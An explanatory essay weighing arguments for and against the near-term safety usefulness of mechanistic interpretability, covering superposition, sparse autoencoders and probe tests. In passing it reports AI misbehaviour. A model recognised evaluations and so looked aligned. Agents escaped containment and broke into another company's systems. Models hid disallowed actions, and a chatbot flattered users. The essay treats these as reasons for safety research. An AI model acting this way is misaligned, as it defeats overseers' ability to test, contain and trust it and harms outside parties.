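# Optimism about mechanistic interpretability: the arguments for and against its near-term usefulness for AI safety

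## What mechanistic interpretability is, and what would count as useful for safety

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. A neural network is a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by running a training procedure that nudges them until the outputs improve, rather than choosing them by hand. The trained network may write good code even though nobody can explain how it does so. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says on the index page of its research that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

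*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work into three steps: break a neural network into parts, describe what each part does, and check the description. Some researchers and companies, including the start-up Goodfire, think this work can soon help make AI systems safe. Others doubt that anyone will understand the networks well enough in time, or that the findings will inform decisions about real systems. Judging between these views requires some vocabulary and a standard for what counts as useful.

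### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

*VASAE* (2026) includes experiments on models of different sizes, among them GPT-2 small and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use for experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 12 layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 tokens and 32 layers. GPT-2 small first replaces each token with a list of 768 numbers (4,096 in the Llama model) and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The sum starts the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. *Can We Locate and Prevent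 Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) compares the residual stream to "working memory". *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) points out that each layer passes on the full state, not just its own contribution. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer has two components. The attention component, made up of 12 "heads" in GPT-2 small, copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP, or feed-forward component, works on one token position at a time. In GPT-2 small it turns the 768 numbers into 3,072, passes each through a simple function that pushes negative values towards zero, and turns the results back into 768 numbers to add to the stream. Each of the 3,072 hidden units is called a neuron and outputs one number.

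An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes while processing an input. Activations change with every input, unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Most of mechanistic interpretability is working out what the activations mean.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a concept that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern across the whole list of numbers that can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each stand for a single word. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen".

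That definition is imprecise. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three ways to tighten it and were satisfied with none. If any function of the input counts as a feature, an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" counts too. If only concepts that people understand count, the definition leaves out anything a network has discovered that people have not, which is a problem for anyone worried about unexpected dangers. They settled for properties that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, and acknowledged that this is slightly circular.

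Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret than if each stood for one feature. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described an image classifier neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation. Anthropic's researchers studied a well-known circuit that uses "induction heads" to continue repeated patterns. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later contains "Ada" again. An attention head in an early layer records at "Lovelace" that the previous token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer finds that record and copies the token at its position, so the model predicts "Lovelace". Researchers can test this account by ablation, which means switching off a part to see what changes. If they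 switch off the first head, the second has no record to find, and the prediction should fail.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) uses as its test case an eight-layer transformer trained only on move lists from random Othello games. A probe on such a model can detect whether the piece on a given square belongs to the player about to move, even though the model's input never included a picture of the board. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

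One such intervention is steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations or subtracting one. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's pre-release tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) present this work as an example for the field to follow in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a strategy statement from Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

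### Three features in two dimensions

The best-known explanation for why a neuron would respond to both cats and cars is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions to represent them.

Suppose a network must keep track of three features of a text, namely that it is in French (A), mentions chess (B) or quotes a statute (C), and has only two numbers to do it with. Give each feature an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

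A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store a text, the network adds up the arrows of the features present. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored pair by that feature's arrow, number by number, and adds the results. For two arrows of length 1 this gives the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. If a, b and c are the strengths of the three features, then

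reading of A = a − 0.5b − 0.5c

So each other active feature takes half its own strength off the reading. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. A common function called the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, cleans up some of it:

| Features present | Readings of A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
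| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly. When two are present, it recovers both at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel, and the network represents the text exactly as it would a text with none of them.

Superposition gives a smaller error than leaving a feature out when features are rare. The alternative to the triangle is to give A and B a dimension each and leave out C. Suppose each feature is present, independently, with probability p, and error is the squared difference between true strength and reading, summed over the features. Leaving out C gives an error of 1 whenever C occurs, so the average error is p. The triangle gives an error of 0.5 when exactly two features coincide and 3 when all three do, which averages 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The triangle's error is about 66 times smaller for features that occur one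 time in a hundred, and slightly larger for features that occur half the time.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that superposition works even better when features are mutually exclusive, because they then never interfere with each other. Related concepts may also share dimensions for reasons that have little to do with a shortage of dimensions. In an example from *Spectral Superposition* (2026), "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle, while "heads" and "tails" lie along a separate axis.

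Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements on their own. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

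Real networks have far more room because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream typically overlap by about 0.04, compared with 0.5 for the toy arrows. But Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and researchers still dispute how well superposition describes real neurons.

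If it does describe them, two things follow for safety work. First, anyone who wants to read the features must find their directions, because neurons can be polysemantic even when each feature has a single meaning. If we treat the two stored numbers in the toy case as neurons, the first is 1 for French and −0.5 for either chess or statutes, and the second is 0.87 for chess and −0.87 for statutes. Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few features, are an attempt to find these directions. Second, steering has side effects. Adding A's arrow to make a text more French lowers the readings for chess and statutes by 0.5 each.

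### Four claims that people run together

Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that seems to represent concealing something from the user. If they report this as a success, they might mean any of four things.

They might mean only that they can describe the direction. They collected the twenty texts with the highest readings, saw that all of them involved hiding something, and wrote down a label. Such a label is easy to produce, because people are good at finding a theme in twenty examples, and it may not fit the thousands of texts with middling readings.

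A stronger claim is that the description predicts behaviour. If it does, the readings should be high on new texts in which the model conceals something, and subtracting the direction should make the model more forthcoming. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) also requires specificity, meaning that unrelated behaviour should not change. If subtracting the direction also makes the model worse at arithmetic, the label doesn't fully describe what the direction does.

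Even if both claims are true, the direction is useful only if a tool that relies on it does some safety job better than a baseline, meaning the simplest rival method. Here the obvious baseline is a second language model that reads the conversation and flags concealment. Orgad and colleagues complain that the field has been "grading on a curve", comparing interpretability methods with each other rather than with ordinary techniques such as prompting or further training. Nanda and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should design new methods only once simple ones have failed. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 result is good evidence of prediction but weaker evidence of an advantage over a baseline, since we can't tell from a rise from 0% to 8% how well more realistic tests would have done.

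The last claim is that the result is strong enough to change a decision about a real system. Beating a baseline does not guarantee this. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad conversations and raises a false alarm on 1% of innocent ones, while its best rival has a false-alarm rate of 2%. In a million conversations, 100 of them bad, the better monitor raises about 10,000 alarms, of which 90 are real. No company could suspend users on that evidence, but it could sensibly use the alarms to choose which conversations its staff should read. Whether a result is strong enough therefore depends on the decision and on how much harm a mistake would do. Orgad and colleagues set a demanding test, counting an action only if people would not have taken it without the finding. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were marked down by at least one reviewer as insufficiently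 actionable.

The later of the four claims can hold even when the earlier ones do not. A probe may beat every baseline even though nobody can explain what it detects, and Nanda and colleagues credit the field's practical successes to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". However, a convincing description does not establish that a tool based on it will be useful.

### The safety jobs, and what "near-term" means

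"Useful for safety" also needs a list of jobs. Five come up repeatedly:

- Auditing a model before release, which means searching it for hidden goals or unwanted behaviour. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report using a tool that translates activations into text during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6.
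- Monitoring a model in use, to catch misbehaviour as it happens.
- Tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour after the fact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions models that attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions.
- Shaping training, by anticipating what a training run will do to a model's behaviour and correcting it.
- Justifying release, by supporting the argument that a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its argument about misalignment from eight claims, one of which is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Part of the support for that claim comes from the company's alignment assessment, and in October 2026 Anthropic described interpretability methods as an important part of how it conducts such assessments.

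Each safety task has its own baseline against which to compare interpretability tools. These tools are white-box methods, which use a model's internals, while most of the alternatives are black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes down. Some tasks also require more than others. An audit that finds one real problem is useful even if it misses others, but an argument for releasing a model has to give grounds for thinking that no serious problems remain.

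Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within "6 to 18 months". Lindsey calls that range the medium term, but 18 months is also a reasonable outer limit for "near-term". Counting from the date of the post, 3 December 2026, a method is useful in the near term if it helps with one of the five jobs today or will do so by about June 2028, on the models companies are releasing by then. Ambitious interpretability, which aims to explain most or all of a network's mechanisms, is unlikely to meet that date. Nanda and colleagues do not rule it out given enough time and investment, but in December 2025 they judged near-complete reverse-engineering to be "far out of reach".

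## Why proponents expect interpretability to succeed in time

Two essays from 2025 make the general case for optimism. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal to an MRI scan that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model, from a tendency to lie to weaknesses that let users get round its safeguards. Eric Ho, the chief executive of Goodfire, gave a more detailed argument in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. His essay dates from that summer or soon after, since it describes a July 2025 episode as recent, in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

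Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in its forecasts. Anthropic has a smaller commercial interest. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially and was investing in interpretability start-ups.

Ho's argument has five premises:

- Researchers can see every weight and activation in a model, and can run as many experiments on it as they can afford.
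- Where researchers have looked, they have found structure that people can understand.
- Some methods find this structure without human guidance, and should improve with more computing power.
- AI agents can do the tedious parts of the work.
- The field is young and tiny. Ho's "best guess" was fewer than 150 full-time researchers in the world, most of them with only a few years on the problem.

Ho concludes that people can build the tools they need before they widely deploy superintelligent models, but concedes that "success is not guaranteed". The premises are mostly reasons to think that the problem is soluble, and people could still fail to solve a soluble problem by that deadline.

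### What full access gives researchers

Ho writes that whatever happens inside a model is "fully observable if we just knew how to look". Anyone with the weights can print out every number the model computes, but how to understand those numbers is an unsolved problem. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers that each update a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. That makes 131,072 residual-stream numbers per token, or about 131 million for a text of a thousand tokens.

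In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, James Henry (2026), a blogger who follows the field, distinguishes being able to look inside a model from understanding what is there. Henry gives the example of a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the diagram doesn't directly show how strong each connection is, whereas AI researchers know every weight exactly.

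Researchers can also do experiments that biologists can't, such as running a model on the same sentence a thousand times and switching off a different neuron each time. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an early and wide-ranging critique, granted all this but thought it "still not enough", partly because researchers had not settled what they were aiming for. Segerie also pointed out that experiments almost always begin with prompts that somebody has written. This limits researchers to testing situations they think of.

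This matters most for deception. Segerie quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, on a model that would seize power if it could but has never had the chance. Such a model may not be planning anything, just as a factory robot has no need to plan for getting lost in a jungle. In that case, its activations would contain no plan to detect.

Access to a model also depends on who is investigating it. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped the closed environments meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own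 researchers couldn't either. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none. This may be partly because the tools weren't ready. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents working through long tasks.

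### Whether the structure found so far is typical

Ho gives impressive examples of understandable structure. Goodfire's researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model. Other researchers found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation.

Rotation can be used to add numbers. If the digits 0 to 9 are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. The two angles add up to 432 degrees, a full turn plus 72, and 72 degrees is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. The numbers 2 and 12 share a position on the circle but not on a helix, which also climbs as the numbers grow.

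Nobody programmed these arrangements, so they are evidence that training can produce orderly mechanisms by itself. But the researchers could check their findings against the known tree of life and the rules of addition. No one has a comparable reference for how a model represents an intention to mislead its users, so Evo 2 is an easier case. Ho recommends scientific models as a testbed for a similar reason, because unlike language models, they usually learn from physical data that researchers can check their findings against.

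Researchers also tend to publish on the mechanisms they managed to explain. Segerie complained that they had picked induction heads, the parts of a model that continue repeated patterns, because these were easy to study. In a famous but narrow success, one team worked out how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" over "John" as the next word in a certain kind of sentence, but did not explain why the model was considering those two names.

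Attempts to extend a finding are a better test, and some have had poor results. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott describe several examples. In a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron. In another dataset, the pattern disappeared and the neuron responded to different kinds of sentences. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that handled one task. Those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly, so other parts of the model must have been involved too.

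Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the underlying premise, which they call the Explanatory View Hypothesis: neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the idea that AI reasoning follows human-graspable steps "just that: an assumption". The helices show that the hypothesis holds for some computations, but how much of a model it covers is an empirical question. Goodfire's position on this has become bolder since Ho wrote. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in even the largest models.

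### Compute, agents and a small field

Computer vision and language modelling advanced rapidly once researchers stopped building in their own preconceptions and relied on data and computing power instead. Ho expects the same to happen in interpretability through unsupervised methods, in which researchers don't specify the concepts to look for. These include sparse autoencoders and linear parameter decomposition, a newer technique that splits up a network's weights rather than its activations.

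A weakness in the comparison is that interpretability methods are trained on only a stand-in for usefulness. In language modelling, more compute could directly reduce the error in predicting the next token, and models with lower error turned out to be more capable. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations accurately, but it can get better at that without becoming more useful to a safety team. Google DeepMind reduced its work on the method in March 2025 after disappointing results. Natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, offer better support for Ho's premise, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the translations became more informative during training. They also acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful translations.

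Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the model's features. If Ho's 150 researchers labeled features full time, at one a minute each, a billion would take them about 55 years.

So the optimistic case needs AI agents to do most of the interpretability research. This is probably the safest of Ho's premises. Anthropic was already using AI to label features in 2025, Goodfire was using agents for research, and agents have improved a great deal since. But developers can use the same agents to make models more capable. If agents double the speed of both kinds of research, both finish sooner but in the same order. The premise supports Ho's conclusion only if agents are better at interpretability than at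 capabilities research, or if companies choose to spend more of their effort on interpretability. Segerie went further and considered automated interpretability research potentially harmful.

Ho and the sceptics differ on how young the field is because they count different work. Hendrycks and Hiscott start with early work on image classifiers and see about fifteen years of effort, millions of dollars and returns that are "roughly nonexistent". Ho sees a handful of people who have worked for a few years. Both descriptions are fair, because intensive work on language models began only around 2021. But Ho compares interpretability only with fields that succeeded, and a field may also stay small because people try it and leave. Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability, and Segerie suspected that it did so because other methods worked better.

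### Biology, weather and the complexity objection

Optimists often point to biology. Living things are complicated, and biologists can't observe them nearly as well as AI researchers can observe a network, yet biology has made enormous progress. Ho and Christopher Potts of Stanford University both make this argument. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) remarks that biologists seem "undaunted" and that AI researchers should be as ambitious.

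Hendrycks and Hiscott draw the opposite lesson from the same science and think that AI researchers should study models from the top down. They define a complex system as one with huge numbers of parts joined by weak, nonlinear connections, and with properties that no small group of its parts has. Meteorologists and psychologists already study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the activity of individual neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that removing entire layers often changes a model's behaviour little, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one of them.

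Genes are a better analogy than weather because, unlike the molecules in a cloud, they were selected for their effects. Training similarly adjusts every weight in a network according to its effect on the output. Biologists have had great success studying single genes. For example, doctors could learn that sickle-cell disease comes from one small change in one protein without understanding the rest of the body.

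Ho likens interpretability tools to the microscope. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria through one in the 1670s, and doctors took about two hundred years to accept that bacteria cause disease. AI research moves much faster than medicine did then, but the comparison is only a reason to expect results eventually, and doesn't support expecting them within 18 months.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could summarise a leading model's behaviour in a paragraph, because its weights fill terabytes. They are surely right, but few people need such a summary. Programmers don't keep a whole operating system in their heads either, and when it crashes, they look for the part responsible. A more serious problem is that any summary omits rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. These omissions matter little when researchers investigate a single incident, because they already know which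 case they care about, but they matter much more in an argument for releasing a model, which has to cover cases that nobody has seen.

Their alternative is representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to detect or change traits such as honesty. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he has a stake in the debate too. In practice, it is close to the probes and steering that many interpretability researchers use. Ho credits biology's progress to studying systems "at different levels of abstraction". Much of the complexity objection is to reverse-engineering networks part by part, so an optimist who gave up on that approach could accept most of the objection.

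### What Potts's replies leave standing

Potts responded to six sceptical views in a piece written in August 2025 for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic had organised. Potts answers the claim that neural networks are impossible to understand by describing them as "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". But Amodei, also an optimist, stresses that networks are grown more than built, so nobody designed the algorithms inside them. An AI agent with internet access isn't a closed system either. Segerie borrows the example of a machine that looks up a recipe and follows it. Studying the machine alone won't reveal what it will cook.

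Potts has a stronger reply to the charge that interpretability has never improved AI. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysing an image classifier to find a better classifier. The discovery of induction heads later led to better state space models, a rival design to the transformer. Examples like these refute the claim that interpretability is useless. However, they are gains in capability, which could make it harder for interpretability to keep up, and Segerie counted faster capabilities progress among the ways that interpretability could do harm.

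On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics, arguing that interpretability had "not really come close" to making AI safer and crediting most of the gains to behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. Both Ho and Potts discuss the version of ChatGPT that began flattering its users to an alarming degree in April 2025. Ho presents the episode as a reason to want interpretability, because OpenAI's testers had felt that something was "off" and had no good way to follow it up. Potts looks at how OpenAI dealt with it. The problem showed up in the model's behaviour, people traced its causes by ordinary analysis, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, none of this required identifying circuits inside the model. Ho describes a need for interpretability, which doesn't show that the tools can meet it.

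Hendrycks and Hiscott's description of the record as "roughly nonexistent" is no longer accurate. Later in 2025, Anthropic used steering to expose misbehaviour that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not shown in ordinary tests, and in 2026 it used natural language autoencoders in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

Two of Segerie's objections still stand after Potts's replies. The first is that, whatever people want to use interpretability for, other methods would probably work better. Only comparisons with good baselines on each task can settle this. The second concerns "enumerative safety", the plan of listing all of a model's features and checking for dangerous ones. Suppose a feature responds to pictures of guns. The model may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognizing guns. Segerie argued that danger lies in how a model combines and uses its features, so even a complete list would not be enough.

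If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would have teams of people and AIs attack the model, and would rely on their findings "in the near term". Potts would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, to prepare for when behavioural tests begin to fail. That may happen soon. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves people less of its reasoning to read.

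### The race and the 2027 target

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence" and said he would "bet strongly" on a reliable MRI for AI within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035. In the same essay, he wrote that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Even if he is right about interpretability, the MRI could therefore arrive three or more years after such AI.

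Amodei proposed three ways to narrow the gap. More researchers would join the field, governments would require companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two over China, and they could use part of that time to work on interpretability. These proposals would not close the gap completely, but Amodei also argued that partial progress helps, since each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems in models.

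Anthropic also set itself the nearer goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. It does not appear to have announced meeting or dropping this goal. If "by 2027" means before the year begins, the deadline is the end of this month, and Anthropic will almost certainly miss it. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that tools for translating activations into text now feed into monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If "by 2027" includes the whole of that year, the goal is still possible, but it would take a large improvement in twelve months from a team whose main aim is no longer to understand models fully.

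The AI progress that interpretability must keep up with has sped up. In April 2025, Amodei wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." By September 2026, he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since the summer and that developers must slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he listed how well developers can look inside a model among the factors that determine whether they lose control of it, and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

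## Sparse autoencoders and the turn to practical tools

Between late 2023 and early 2025, interpretability researchers put a great deal of work into sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAEs seemed to be the kind of method Ho's argument depends on, one that is unsupervised and improves with more computing power. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then stopped trying to explain whole networks, partly because SAEs had disappointing test results. Anthropic's team has since changed direction too, for partly different reasons.

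### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network meant to separate a model's overlapping features. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, collect its activations at one point in the network, and train the SAE on them without changing the model.

An SAE processes an activation in three steps:

1. It takes in the activation, x. In Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model that researchers used in most of the tests below, x might be the 3,584 numbers in the residual stream for one token.
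2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of strengths, f₁ to fₙ. It multiplies x by a table of weights, adds an offset and replaces negative results with zero. Researchers call each entry in the list a latent, and hope that it corresponds to one feature.
3. A decoder multiplies each strength by that latent's own arrow, a direction in the space of activations, and adds up the results. The sum is x̂, a reconstruction of the original activation.

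Training adjusts the weights and arrows to make the following quantity as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the total when latents switch on, and λ sets how much it counts. The arrows all have length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without switching off any latents, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the arrows.

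The earlier toy example, in which a network stores French (A), chess (B) and statutes (C) in two numbers, shows why the penalty is necessary. A French text about chess has the stored pair (0.5, 0.87). Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 rebuild that pair exactly, but so do 2, 2 and 1, or 11, 11 and 10, because the three arrows cancel when added in equal amounts. All three answers have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty favors the correct one because its strengths add up to 2, rather than 5 or 32.

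The sparsest answer isn't always the true one. Suppose the SAE has a spare fourth latent and French texts about chess are common. Training can point that latent's arrow at (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1, and represent those texts with a single strength of 1. This halves the penalty, but the SAE now has a "French chess" latent that matches no feature of the network. Researchers have found a related distortion in real SAEs, called feature absorption, in which the latent for a general concept stays off when a more specific latent covers the case.

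Google DeepMind has published SAEs for Gemma-2-9B with about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. One of the SAEs with 131,000 latents has an average of 114 active on each token, fewer than one in a thousand. Some newer designs penalise the number of active latents instead of their total strength, and others keep only the strongest few.

The latents start out unlabeled. To label one, researchers usually show a language model texts that activate the latent strongly, weakly or not at all, and ask the model what the activating texts have in common. They test the label by having a language model use it to predict how active the latent will be on other texts.

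Sparse autoencoders excited people partly because nobody has to decide in advance which concepts to look for, which is valuable if the dangerous ones are ones nobody has thought of. Training also requires only activations, and a model can produce as many of those as researchers' budgets allow. DeepMind's team recalls in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it hoped for "an interpretable representation of any activation", and that the method did not break down when researchers applied it to frontier models.

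### What a good reconstruction score can hide

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare the latents with, so in the first half of 2024 DeepMind's team judged SAEs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. One way to measure this is to replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and check how much worse it gets at predicting the next token.

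Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that splicing an SAE into a model did very large damage to its performance, even though the damage looked small by the usual measures. Bushnaq estimated that splicing in one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

To see how both can be true, suppose that a model has a prediction loss of 2.0, where lower is better. Splicing in an SAE raises the loss to 2.2. Replacing the activation with zeros instead would wreck the model and raise the loss to 10. A common score, "loss recovered", measures how much of that damage the SAE avoids:

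(10 − 2.2) / (10 − 2.0) = 97.5%

But the last few tenths of loss take the most compute to remove. Some loss is unavoidable because no model could predict every next word. In a scaling law that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, the unavoidable part is about 1.7, and the rest is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.15. In this example, the SAE raises the avoidable part from 0.3 to 0.5. Training a better model to bring it back down to 0.3 would take roughly 30 times as much compute. So an SAE with a score of 97.5% can leave a model performing as if its developer had used about 3% of the compute. Tracing a circuit through several layers requires splicing in several SAEs, which may degrade performance further.

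Leo Gao, who has developed SAEs at OpenAI, replied that Bushnaq was basically right and that comparing with zeroed activations gives "misleadingly big numbers". Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, also agreed, but cautioned that the conversion into compute is rough because it is hard to find the right scaling curve for a given model. He guessed that SAEs could be useful despite the damage.

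For safety, what an SAE misses matters more than how much it misses. An SAE could miss half of a model's features, or even 90% of them, and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. DeepMind's team found that larger SAEs captured concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error. The error therefore contains real concepts as well as noise, and by December 2025 the team saw no sign that it was going away. A safety team that inspects an SAE's latents can't assume that they include every dangerous concept in the model.

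There is no list of the true features in a real model's activations, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features and counted how many they recovered. Three of the four leading designs tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate into features, but the result shows that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right ones.

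Average interpretability scores can mislead as well. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the extreme example of a hypothetical SAE with 131,000 latents. About 4,000 incomprehensible latents account for nearly all of its performance, while each of the others responds only to one specific pair of words. About 97% of the latents would be easy to understand, but understanding them would explain almost nothing about the model. The team recommends giving more weight to latents that are active more often.

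### Tests against simple rivals

A more informative test is to use SAEs for a task people care about and see whether a simpler method does it better. Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The obvious baseline was an ordinary linear probe, which can use all 3,584 numbers in the activation. Such a probe may also learn accidental patterns in its training data, such as harmful prompts happening to be shorter. The team expected a probe restricted to a few SAE latents, each with a clear meaning, to avoid these patterns and so do better on unfamiliar prompts.

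They trained the probes on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts. To make the task harder, they combined some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's refusals. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

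The team scored each probe by the probability that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 in training and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training prompts. Probes that used around 20 latents fitted them but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

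The team also trained ordinary probes on the SAEs' reconstructions to find out what information gets lost. The probes' score fell by only 0.002 on prompts similar to the training set, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts. The larger drop matters for a monitor, which has to handle unfamiliar prompts because people keep inventing new jailbreaks.

It is unclear why the latents did so badly when an ordinary probe found a useful direction. The model may not represent "harmful intent" as a single concept, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't have a latent for it. Or the SAEs may have failed to learn the concept.

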